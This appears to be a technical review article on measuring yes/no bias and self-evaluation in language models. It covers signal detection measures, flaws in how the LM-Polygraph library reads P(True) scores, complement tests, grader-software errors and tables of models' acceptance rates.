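A coin flip has a bias of 0 and a floor of 0.5, whatever the share of correct answers. This fixed reference point is the floor's main advantage over accuracy. Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models on yes-or-no logic questions about words such as "probably" and "might". Qwen3-0.6B said yes to nearly everything, so its floor was 0.095, even though its accuracy of 54.8% looked slightly better than chance. Only nine models had a floor above 0.5.

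A model that is mostly guessing can also have a bias near zero. Llama 3.1 8B had a bias of +0.03 and a floor of 0.47 because it was close to guessing on both kinds of question. The floor can also fall when a model gives no clear yes or no, because the study counted this as an error. DeepSeek-R1 7B did this on 61.5% of the questions, so its floor of 0.001 reflects these errors as well as any lean toward yes or no.

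### Separating ability from leaning

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates how well a judge can tell two kinds of thing apart from how readily it says yes. Applied to correct and incorrect answers, the theory assumes that the judge has some evidence that each answer is correct and says yes when that evidence exceeds a threshold. Correct answers give more evidence on average, but some incorrect answers give more than some correct ones.

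Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the acceptance rate for correct answers and F is the acceptance rate for wrong ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0. For the fourth judge, H is 0.95 and F is 0.60. Since z(0.95) is about 1.64 and z(0.60) is about 0.25, d′ is about 1.39 and c is about −0.95. A negative c means the judge leans toward yes, and a positive c means it leans toward no. The sign of c reverses in studies that treat a wrong answer as the thing to detect, so comparing results requires checking which convention each study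 uses. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), for example, measures d′ and c for error detection.

Dong and colleagues show why one accuracy figure is not enough. On a test of when to call an external tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini were about equally able to tell the cases apart, with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it most of the time, often needlessly, so the two models need opposite corrections.

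When most answers are correct, some readiness to say yes raises accuracy. If the fourth judge kept its d′ but had a c of zero, it would accept about 76% of correct answers and reject about 76% of wrong ones, and its accuracy on the 100 answers would fall from 78.5% to about 76%. Accuracy is highest, at 79%, when c is about −0.61, so the judge leans in the right direction but too far. If accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one, the best c is higher.

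The value of c also depends on the answers being judged. If we replaced the 30 plausible mistakes with obvious ones and the same judge accepted only 5% of them, c would be zero, even though the judge's threshold had not moved. Dong and colleagues therefore warn against comparing c across benchmarks. Comparing models that judge the same answers is safer.

The formulas don't work for a completely stuck judge. An always-yes judge has H = F = 1, and z(1) is infinite, so d′ is undefined. A common remedy is the log-linear correction, which *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) also uses. It adds 0.5 to each count of yes verdicts and 1 to the number of answers that count is divided by. The always-yes judge then has H = 70.5/71 and F = 30.5/31, which give a c of −2.30 and a d′ of 0.31. The true d′ should be zero, and the 0.31 appears only because there are more correct answers than wrong ones.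 A small d′ from an almost stuck judge may therefore not reflect any ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

The simple formulas also assume that the evidence is equally spread out for correct and wrong answers. Cacioli tested this on three language models, using the probability of an answer's own tokens as the evidence. The spread for wrong answers was 0.52 to 0.84 times the spread for correct ones. With a ratio of 0.6, the same judge could have a d′ of 0.8 at a lenient threshold that accepts 84% of wrong answers and 1.6 at a strict threshold that accepts 16%. Its AUROC would be the same at both thresholds, so AUROC is the safer measure of ability when the scores are available.

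### Why agreement with oneself is a poor test

One check is whether a model judges its own answers correct. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) mentions that ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. The paper uses "generator-validator consistency" to mean agreement between the answer a model generates and its verdict on that answer.

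In its simplest form, this measure is the yes-rate on the model's own answers. In the 100-answer example, the always-yes judge would be 100% consistent, while a perfect judge would be 70% consistent because it would reject the 30 wrong answers.

Li and colleagues changed the test so that a model that always gives the same reply, such as "True" or "A", scores about 50%, no better than chance. In one version, the model writes either a correct answer or a deliberately wrong one, chosen at random, and is consistent if it later accepts the correct answers and rejects the wrong ones. In the other version, the model chooses between two options in random order, such as its intended correct answer and a misleading one.

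GPT-4 averaged 75.8% on this test, and Alpaca-30B, a smaller open model, averaged 59.9%. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on trivia, where it chose between two answers, but 75.6% on arithmetic, where it judged one answer at a time, as in P(True).

Even the revised test measures whether a model's verdicts match its intentions more than whether they are correct. Suppose the model tries to answer 50 questions correctly and gets 35 right, then writes 50 deliberately wrong answers, all of them actually wrong. A perfect judge would accept the 35 correct answers and reject the other 65. The test would mark it inconsistent on the 15 unintended mistakes, for a score of 85%. Deliberate errors may also be easier to spot than unintended ones. When Li and colleagues trained Alpaca on its own consistent examples, its consistency rose from 60% to 93%, but its accuracy in judging answers improved by only 6.3% across the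 tasks.

A more recent version compares scores over many candidate answers. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, point out that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both be correct, although a model is much more likely to write the first. To correct for this, they compare an answer's probability when the prompt asks for a correct answer with its probability when the prompt asks for an incorrect one. If "heart attack" has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.006 and "myocardial infarction" has 0.03 and 0.0003, both ratios are 100 and the phrases get the same corrected score.

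The test then measures how well these corrected scores correlate with the judge's log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. A judge that gives every answer the same score shows no correlation. But adding a constant to every log-odds value leaves the correlation unchanged, so a judge that ranks answers well could do well on this test and still accept every answer.

### Asking the opposite question

The complement test compares the probabilities a model gives to a claim and its opposite, so it needs no reference answers. If a model gives a probability of 0.8 to "this answer is correct", it should give 0.2 to "this answer is incorrect", because exactly one of the two is true. A model biased towards "yes" gives both claims a high probability, so the sum exceeds 1, while a bias towards "no" brings the sum below 1.

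*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) reports this test on three small open models. Each model saw an earlier estimate of its own and those of several simulated peers, then wrote its probability as a number. When the researchers reversed a claim, they also reversed these estimates, turning 0.7 into 0.3. On 2,304 such requests from a simulated network, Qwen3-4B's probabilities for a claim and its reversal summed to 1.18 on average.

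Its average sum on 48 real fact-checking claims was similar, at 1.19, but some pairs summed to more than 1 and others to less, so their errors partly cancelled. The average distance from 1 was 0.33. Both figures are worth reporting, because the average sum shows the direction of a lean and the average distance shows the size of the errors without letting opposite ones cancel.

Difficulty with the word "not" cannot explain all of this. Imel and Qi also used 24 invented situations with exactly two outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue, and stated both outcomes without negation. All three models still failed. The error was two to ten times as large as the change from an ordinary rewording. When the prompt contained evidence of what had happened, however, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B were perfectly consistent on nearly three quarters of the pairs.

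P(True) usually relies on token probabilities, which can fail differently from numbers the model writes out. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested both with Qwen3.8-27B on 160 items, each with three possible labels. For every label, the study asked the model both whether the label applied and whether it did not.

| Score from Qwen3.8-27B | Average sum | Average distance from 1 | Yes to both, of 480 pairs | No to both, of 480 pairs |
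|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.74 | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |
| Probability written as a number | 1.05 | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |

The same model leaned toward no under one method and slightly toward yes under the other, so the lean depends on both the model and the method. Not all models fail badly. Jev's average distance from 1 was 0.064, and *Beyond Calibration* cites an earlier study in which GPT-5's probabilities for opposites added up to almost exactly 1.

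Passing the complement test does not show that a model judges answers well. Imel and Qi note that a model that always answers 0.5 is perfectly consistent. A model that gives every answer 0.95 for "correct" and 0.05 for "incorrect" is also perfectly consistent, although it would accept all 30 wrong answers in the example. The test can detect a preference for the word "yes" but not a general tendency to regard answers as correct.

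*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) distinguishes three things that a single yes-or-no reply mixes together: the verdict, a preference for one of the two words, and a preference for whichever option comes first in the prompt. Reversed questions help to separate them. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models whether using a tool was wise, and also whether it was a mistake, so that "no" meant opposite things in the two versions. In four models, a preference for the word "no" accounted for most of the apparent reluctance to act. The other twelve remained reluctant after the researchers removed that preference.

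## Does the score measure the reply the model is about to give?

A preference for the word "no" can explain a verdict that never changes only if the software reads the score where the model is about to give a verdict. Every token has some probability at every position, so software that looks up "True" always finds a number. If the model is about to write "C" or "The" instead, that number may be smaller than one in a billion, but the software can still rank answers by it.

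### Two quantities in one number

The option mass, M, is the total probability that the permitted replies hold at the position where the software reads the score. If the permitted replies are "True" and "False", M is the sum of their probabilities. R is the share of M that belongs to "True". Therefore

P(True) = M × R

log P(True) = log M + log R

Dividing P(True) by M, which is known as renormalising, leaves only R. If M is close to 1 for every answer, the division changes almost nothing. If M is small and varies between answers, it can reverse their order, as in this invented example with logarithms to base 10:

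| Answer | M | R | P(True) | log M | log R | log P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 | −4.00 | −0.05 | −4.05 |
| Y | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.0004 | −3.00 | −0.40 | −3.40 |

The model gives "True" a much higher probability than "False" for X and a slightly lower one for Y, so the renormalised score ranks X first. But raw P(True) is more than four times as high for Y, because the model was ten times as likely to start its reply with one of the two words. M can easily outweigh R in this way because it can differ by a factor of thousands or millions between questions, whereas a rise in R from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies raw P(True) by only nine.

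A small M can also make every verdict a no. P(True) cannot exceed M, so if M is below 0.5 for every answer, every raw score falls below a threshold of 0.5, even where R is 0.99.

Researchers have measured option mass under several names. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) calls it probability mass and finds that chat-trained models usually put more of it on the expected words than their base versions do. Chat models can still begin with other words. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), GPT-4 tended to put less probability on the permitted numbers when words such as "Given" and "The" were among the likely first tokens. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) calls it coverage and notes that a low value does not invalidate the comparison between the permitted replies. R still shows which of them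 the model favours, but not whether that preference follows correctness.

### What LM-Polygraph reads

LM-Polygraph, the software library that Agnimo and colleagues used, computes raw P(True) by default. The prompt in *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.prompt* follows the 2022 template, offering the options "(A) True" and "(B) False" and ending with "The possible answer is:". The code then looks up the log-probability of "True" as the first token of the reply, and *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.p_true* reverses its sign to make an uncertainty score. The code never looks up "False", so it cannot divide by M. A model that follows the prompt would also probably start its reply with a label, "(A" or "(B", rather than "True".

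The 2022 models continued the prompt's unfinished sentence, but for a chat model the software marks the whole prompt as a user's message and opens a new reply, which can start in any way. In LM-Polygraph's version of the exam benchmark MMLU, the quoted question also has its own instruction to reply with only the letter of the right option, so the prompt contains two requests and the model may follow the quoted instruction first.

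*Scoring the Wrong Question* tested this with the library's code on 500 MMLU questions and 500 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, that did not reason before replying. Each model judged its own answers.

For the three Qwen models, from smallest to largest, the most probable first token on MMLU was a bare letter from A to D on 387, 496 and 500 of the 500 items. On 179, 215 and 129 of those items, the letter was C or D, which are not verdict labels. TriviaQA has no lettered options, and there the models mostly followed the prompt, with "(A" or "(B" as the most probable token on 500, 500 and 463 items. On both datasets, the library looked up "True", but the median option mass of "True" and "False" for these models was at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ on MMLU and 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ on TriviaQA.

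To check what the letters meant, the researchers replaced each model's proposed MMLU answer with a wrong letter. With Qwen3-8B, the most probable token was a bare letter on all 500 items. It was the right answer to the quoted question on 289 items, the wrong letter from the prompt on 105 and some other letter on 106. On 132 items it was a correct C or D, so the model was answering the question rather than judging the proposed answer. When the researchers deleted the quoted instruction from the original prompts, a letter was the most probable token on 0, 0 and 3 items for the three Qwen models.

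The problem also occurred in a large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, where "True" and "False" had a median combined probability of about one in a million on MMLU and four in a million on TriviaQA. Across all nine models the researchers checked, the two words reached a combined probability of 0.5 on one MMLU item and no TriviaQA items. A threshold of 0.5 on the raw score would therefore have rejected practically every answer, right or wrong. LM-Polygraph's users normally rank answers by the score instead of applying that threshold, but the result shows that a yes-rate near zero can result solely from how the score is read from the model.

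### Five readouts compared

Earlier work on multiple-choice tests had found similar problems. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores often did not match the answers that chat-trained models then wrote. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) describe two ways this happens. The most probable first token may not be an option letter, like the "I" in "I believe the answer is A". It may also be an option letter used as an ordinary word, like the first "A" in "A possible answer could be C".

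Their remedy is an answer stem, text such as "The correct option is:" that the software inserts at the start of the model's reply. The model then continues the sentence instead of choosing how to begin. Across 14 benchmarks, stems raised the average accuracy of eight models by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B gained the most, and its MMLU accuracy rose from 33.9% to 72.1%. Adding an instruction to the prompt was less dependable. It raised Gemma-2-9B to 70.2% but lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B from 65.1% to 58.1%, whereas the stem raised Mistral-Nemo-12B to 66.0%.

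*Scoring the Wrong Question* applied this remedy to P(True) and compared it with four other readouts. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three Qwen models, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Readout | What the software reads | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Raw probability of "True" at the start of the reply | 0.503 [0.464, 0.540] | 0.473 [0.448, 0.497] |
| Renormalised | "True" against "False" at the same position | 0.660 [0.624, 0.694] | 0.860 [0.836, 0.882] |
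| Labels in place | "(A" against "(B" at the same position | 0.563 [0.520, 0.606] | 0.857 [0.833, 0.880] |
| After an answer stem | "A" against "B" after "The possible answer is (" | 0.632 [0.595, 0.669] | 0.868 [0.844, 0.890] |
| Instruction deleted | Raw probability of "True", without the quoted instruction | 0.587 [0.552, 0.623] | 0.731 [0.704, 0.758] |

Renormalising requires one more number from the same run of the model, and it raised the TriviaQA average from below chance to 0.860. The renormalised score, R, was informative even though "True" and "False" usually had a combined probability of less than one in ten million. Reading the labels in place worked about as well on TriviaQA, where their combined probability was at least 98% on the median item. It worked much less well on MMLU, where answer letters had replaced the labels.

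The stem raised the median option mass above 0.999 on each Qwen model. Its AUROCs differed from those of renormalising by −0.028 on MMLU and +0.008 on TriviaQA, and both intervals included zero. The higher option mass therefore did not clearly improve the ranking on these questions.

A preference for one letter could have distorted the stem's MMLU result, because "A" was both a possible answer and the label for "True". To control for this, the researchers also compared answers only with others that had the same letter. The stem's advantage over the library readout was still 0.133.

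The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | MMLU, library | MMLU, renormalised | MMLU, stem | TriviaQA, library | TriviaQA, renormalised | TriviaQA, stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.423 | 0.674 | 0.610 | 0.185 | 0.859 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.474 | 0.592 | 0.617 | 0.395 | 0.868 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.611 | 0.715 | 0.669 | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.664 | 0.832 | 0.829 |

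With Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, a random wrong answer had a higher library score than a random correct one about four times in five. M helps explain such reversals. On MMLU, where the researchers separated the two parts for this model, M alone had an AUROC of 0.353 and R alone had 0.674. Qwen3-4B tended to put more probability on its chosen letter when its answer was right, which left less for "True" and "False" and so lowered the score.

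On Llama-3-8B, M had the opposite effect. Correct MMLU answers tended to have a higher M, which alone had an AUROC of 0.617, and the library readout did better than both the renormalised score and the stem. It beat the stem by 0.061, with an interval that just included zero. On TriviaQA, the same model gained 0.164 from the stem. Raw P(True) can therefore rank answers well, but part of the ranking may come from how likely the model is to use the words "True" and "False".

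The repair also changes how P(True) ranks against other methods. Among the 14 scores in the library's default set that need only one generated answer, the original P(True) came twelfth on TriviaQA. The best of the 14 was the likelihood of the answer's tokens, at 0.815. P(True) after the stem scored 0.053 higher (interval 0.024 to 0.082).

### A forecast that renormalising did not repair

A second task in the paper shows that R can also be useless. The model saw a short note about a passage, and a multiple-choice question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It had to forecast how many of 100 readers who saw only the note would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The forecast was the average of these five numbers, weighted by their renormalised probabilities. The researchers compared the forecast with whether the same model answered correctly from the note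 alone.

In one example, Qwen3-4B gave "A" a probability of almost exactly 1 and the five numbers a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹². When the researchers let the model write freely, it wrote "A" and then its forecast, "50", one line after the position that the software had read.

On 240 passages, the renormalised forecast had an average AUROC of 0.493 [0.439, 0.546] across the three Qwen models. The most probable of the five numbers was usually 10 (on 223, 236 and 187 passages for the three models). After the stem "Out of 100 such readers, about", the average AUROC rose to 0.615 [0.560, 0.669]. The forecasts still had an average Brier score of 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 from a constant forecast of 0.5, so the stem improved the ranking but did not make the probabilities trustworthy.

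Using the number that the model wrote did not solve the problem either. Qwen3-14B wrote 70 for 232 of the 240 passages, so its forecasts could not distinguish most passages from one another. Averaged over the three Qwen models and Llama-3-8B, the written forecasts had an AUROC of 0.536, compared with 0.613 for the probabilities after the stem.

Changes to the prompt had mixed results. When the researchers put markers around the quoted question and told Qwen3-4B not to answer it, 43 of 64 items still had an option mass below 0.5, compared with 2 after the stem. They also tried two complete prompts written by another language model that had not been told about the problem. None of the eight models tested with these prompts mostly began with an answer letter, but on each prompt, three models still had a median option mass below 0.5.

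### Models that reason before they reply

Reasoning models usually start with a marker that opens a passage of reasoning, and only later give a reply. LM-Polygraph leaves reasoning on for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and the marker was the most probable token on all 64 items that the researchers checked. The library's step for collecting answers also failed in the 500-item tests, where each "answer" from these two models was only the marker and a line break, so there was nothing to judge.

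Software can avoid this by closing the reasoning before it starts. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025), which predicts the type of a reply from its first token, inserts an empty reasoning passage and reads the token after it. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) also closes the reasoning, then adds the stem "Confidence: 0." so the model continues with a digit. Both methods read the right part of the reply, but they measure the model's judgement without its usual reasoning. A model that normally checks an answer first could reach a different verdict after the check.

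### Looking up the right token

Even at the right position, the software may read the probability of the wrong version of a word. "True", "TRUE" and " True" with a space in front can all be different tokens, and each may hold part of the probability. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) adds up the probabilities of the common versions of each word before comparing "True" with "False". This prevents a change in capitalization from looking like a change in confidence, but it does not guarantee a useful score. The method's AUROC was 0.886 for Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, but 0.363 for TinyLlama on questions about common misconceptions.

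*Mind the Gap* (2025) tested two ways of handling the space after "Answer:" in multiple-choice questions, using 15 models. The software either put the space in the prompt and looked up the probability of "D", or treated the space as part of the answer token and looked up the probability of " D". This choice changed accuracy by up to 11% and changed which model ranked first on MMLU. Including the space in the answer token usually gave better accuracy and calibration.

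Two replies can also begin with the same token, and then their first-token scores are identical. *Scoring the Wrong Question* found that " (A)" and " (B)", each with a leading space, share a first token on all 11 models whose tokenisers it checked. Yes-or-no replies would be easier to separate, since " yes" and " no" start with different tokens on all 11. Ending the answer stem with the opening bracket avoids the problem, because the next token is then "A" or "B".

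A high option mass does not rule out this fault. With G-Eval, a published prompt for rating summaries, adding a space before each of the five ratings raised the option mass on Qwen3-4B from about 0.00001 to 0.994. But the space was its own token, so all five ratings got the same score. The calculation must also count a shared token only once, because a version that counted it for every option gave a total "probability" of 4.985.

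A score can also depend on which token the model writes. CVS Health's *P(True)*, a documentation page for the software library uqlm, describes a score that equals the probability of "True" if the model writes "True", and 1 minus the probability of "False" if it writes "False". In the second case, the score counts the probability of all other tokens towards "True". If "False" has probability 0.3, "True" has 0.2 and many other tokens share the rest, a model that writes "False" gets a score of 0.7. At a threshold of 0.5 that would be a yes, although the score renormalised over the two options is 0.4.

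### The same design in grading software

Two software packages that use language models to grade answers contain similar readouts. AlpacaEval reads the probabilities of fixed verdict labels in 12 of its 44 grader configurations. At least 14 of the 805 instructions it quotes to the grader require their own fixed answer format. On 64 test items, AlpacaEval's labels had a median option mass of 1.000 with each of the three Qwen3 models. The median was below 0.001 with Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B, whose chat formats leave out a final space or line break.

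Of the 131 OpenCompass configurations that use a model as grader, 27 quote a lettered question and take the first capital A or B in the grader's reply as the verdict. "A" means correct and "B" means incorrect, so a grader that answers the quoted question with "B" marks the proposed answer wrong. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to grade one correct and one incorrect answer to each of 500 MMLU questions. It made 23 errors in 1,000 verdicts, and they attribute about 19 of these to cases where the question's correct option had the same letter as the wrong verdict.

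They then reordered the options in 500 cases. The grader gave 44 wrong verdicts when the correct option had the same letter as the wrong verdict, but only one when the correct option was C or D. In the original order, every reply contained a valid verdict letter, so a check for malformed replies would have missed the errors. OpenCompass reads the written reply rather than probabilities, so reading the reply does not prevent errors when the reply answers a different question.

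### What this means for published P(True) results

Poor results from LM-Polygraph's default P(True) are weak evidence that a model cannot judge its own answers. The chat models that Agnimo and colleagues compared could have the same problem, and differences in M might explain why P(True) ranked answers in opposite directions on different models. The reported AUROCs do not separate M from R, so they cannot settle this. The readout is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Agnimo and colleagues also got poor results in a check that used written verdicts.

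*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) found P(True) mostly no better than random and suggested that its models were too small to recognise gaps in their knowledge. However, the prediction–rejection ratio was negative in all seven groups of answer lengths, and as low as −0.51, which suggests that P(True) often ranked worse answers above better ones. A varying M is one possible cause. The paper's models had no chat training and continued the prompt, so the Qwen3 experiments do not directly test whether M was the cause.

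The new AUROCs come from only four models, each with at most 14 billion parameters, and two sets of questions, so they do not show how much older rankings would change or whether renormalising or a stem is the better general fix. Models behind a commercial interface are even harder to check. In the tests for *Do Stop Me Now*, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash returned only the 20 most probable tokens. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* notes that a label missing from such a list does not have a probability of zero. Even a correct readout can give nearly every answer a score above 0.5 if the model leans towards yes, or below 0.5 if it leans towards no.

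### Checks before using the score

*Scoring the Wrong Question* recommends six checks. Only the last requires answers whose correctness is known.

1. Calculate the option mass at the position where the software reads the score. A median below 0.5 means that, on at least half of the items, the model will probably start with something else.
2. Find the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. If it is an answer letter where the prompt asks for a verdict, the model may be answering the quoted question.
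3. Let the model continue from that position and read the text. On Llama-3-8B, an apparent answer "A" turned out to be the start of phrases such as "A clever question!"
4. Tokenise the permitted replies as continuations of the actual prompt, and make sure that their first tokens differ.
5. Inspect the last characters of the prompt after chat formatting, and test whether a space is missing. In the forecasting task, adding one to Mistral-7B's prompt made a digit the most probable token on 63 of 64 items.
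6. Try an answer stem, repeat the other checks with it, and measure again how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

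## Which models lean to yes, which to no, and how much does wording matter?

In the studies that report acceptance rates, models judging their own answers mostly err towards yes. On other yes-or-no questions, about as many models lean to no as to yes, and two sizes of the same model can lean in opposite directions. Rewording a positive question usually has a modest effect on average, but adding the word "not" can reverse most of a model's verdicts.

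### Acceptance rates on models' own answers

Studies of self-evaluation usually report AUROC or calibration error, and neither shows which way a model leans. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports acceptance rates. Six open models that accept images answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then saw the image, the question and its own answer in a fresh context and judged whether the answer was correct.

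On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and 48.5% of all verdicts were mistaken. In 27 of the 30 model-dataset combinations, the model accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than it rejected right ones. The six models include general ones, such as Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 4 E4B, and medical ones, such as MedGemma 1.5, so the lean to yes was not limited to one developer's models.

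Jin and colleagues also compared medical with general image questions on five models, and false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on the medical ones. A model's yes-rate on everyday photographs would therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour on X-rays.

*Hard2Verify* had three frontier models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, write solutions to olympiad problems and then judge every step. Human experts had marked the same steps. Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also rejected a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in the other two models' solutions. That lower rejection rate may not be favouritism, because GPT-5 also rejected a smaller share of the wrong steps in Gemini's solutions than in its own or Claude's, which suggests that Gemini's errors were hard to spot.

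On most problems, each of the three models agreed with the experts on a larger share of its own steps than it had got right when writing them. The two shares would be equal if a model accepted every step, so the difference shows that the models caught some of their own mistakes.

*Hard2Verify* gives fuller figures for all 1,860 steps combined, regardless of who wrote them. Experts marked 58% of the steps as correct, so a perfect judge would have a yes-rate of 58%. The yes-rates in the table can be calculated from the other two columns.

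| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.3% | 47.6% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.9% | 36.0% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 95% |

All 23 prompted judges in the study erred towards yes on single steps. The two best judges erred towards no on whole solutions, which count as accepted only if the judge accepts every step. GPT-5 accepted 85.7% of the correct solutions and rejected 93.7% of the flawed ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 81.0% and rejected 90.5%. One mistaken "no" is enough to reject a long correct proof, while the judge often has several chances to find something wrong in a flawed one.

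These three frontier models date from 2025, and newer models may have different rates. The rates come from the judges' written verdicts, not P(True) scores. Phalod, Jin et al., and Gulati and Wunder tested only open models on their own answers, and none gives a P(True) yes-rate for a frontier model.

### Five open models and two kinds of question

Phalod compared P(True) with the likelihood of the answer on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The software took the option whose tokens had the highest average log-probability as the model's answer, rather than having the model write one, and then asked the same model whether that answer was true or false.

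The table gives AUROCs. The scores in the last two columns need no second call to the model. "Average" is the score used to choose the answer, and "total" sums the log-probabilities without dividing by the number of tokens. Choosing by total can give a different answer, so its AUROC applies to a slightly different set of answers.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | P(True) | Average likelihood | Total likelihood |
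|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2% | 0.886 | 0.555 | 0.753 |
| ARC | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.2% | 0.765 | 0.557 | 0.693 |
| ARC | Phi-2 | 53.4% | 0.759 | 0.547 | 0.693 |
| ARC | TinyLlama-1.1B | 27.9% | 0.525 | 0.484 | 0.537 |
| ARC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 27.8% | 0.463 | 0.511 | 0.533 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 52.9% | 0.667 | 0.593 | 0.742 |
| TruthfulQA | Phi-2 | 46.8% | 0.608 | 0.590 | 0.659 |
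| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.9% | 0.548 | 0.611 | 0.634 |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 40.1% | 0.494 | 0.614 | 0.578 |
| TruthfulQA | TinyLlama-1.1B | 26.5% | 0.363 | 0.562 | 0.503 |

TinyLlama's AUROC of 0.363 on TruthfulQA means that a randomly chosen wrong answer got a higher P(True) than a randomly chosen right one about 64% of the time, counting ties as half. A system that kept the answers with the highest P(True) would have done worse than one that chose at random. DeepSeek's AUROC of 0.463 on ARC is much closer to 0.5, which is chance level.

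None of these AUROCs shows whether a model leans to yes or no, but TinyLlama's calibration error on TruthfulQA shows that its P(True) scores were too high on average. The error was 0.591, and only 26.5% of the answers were correct. Scores that were too low can account for at most 0.265 of the error, since no score can be below zero, so at least 0.326 came from scores that were too high. If the whole error came from scores that were too high, the average P(True) was about 0.86.

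P(True) was most useful for Qwen2.5-7B on ARC. Keeping the half of answers with the highest P(True) left an error rate of 12.1%, compared with 36.2% for average likelihood and 14.8% for total likelihood. On TruthfulQA, the same procedure left an error rate of 35.1% with P(True) and 25.7% with total likelihood, which takes less computation. If P(True) had been compared only with average likelihood, it would have seemed worth the extra model call on both tests.

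Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but size did not explain the differences between families. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B is the largest of the five models, yet the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen had a much higher AUROC on ARC. The DeepSeek model is a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and such a model normally reasons before it replies. Its AUROC may have been lower because Phalod read the score at the next token, before the model had reasoned or was ready to give a verdict.

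### Yes-or-no questions in general

Tests on other yes-or-no questions cover more models, but they measure a model's general tendency to answer yes or no rather than how it evaluates its own answers. In Hasan and colleagues' test of 29 models, a typical prompt states that someone must be at a party and asks whether it is true that the person will probably be there. The correct answer is yes. In other prompts, the conclusion does not follow, as when "might" becomes "probably". Every question also has a negated version, such as "Is it false that...?", with the opposite correct answer.

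As before, bias is a model's accuracy where yes is correct minus its accuracy where no is correct, so a positive value means a lean to yes. The floor is the lower of the two accuracies. The third column below is calculated from the study's accuracies and leaves out the negated questions, which makes it closer to P(True), where the question is normally not negated.

| Model | Bias, all questions | Bias, positive questions | Floor, all questions |
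|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | +0.84 | +0.97 | 0.095 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | +0.53 | +0.70 | 0.212 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.57 | −0.52 | 0.274 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.28 | +0.54 | 0.398 |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.39 | −0.26 | 0.377 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.17 | −0.01 | 0.594 |
| Gemma 3 1B | +0.74 | +0.87 | 0.133 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.02 | +0.36 | 0.518 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.03 | +0.20 | 0.591 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.66 | −0.54 | 0.233 |
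| Gemma 4 12B | −0.13 | +0.23 | 0.614 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.675 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B (distilled) | +0.82 | +0.77 | 0.074 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | +0.73 | +0.60 | 0.218 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.51 | −0.70 | 0.254 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.03 | −0.06 | 0.469 |
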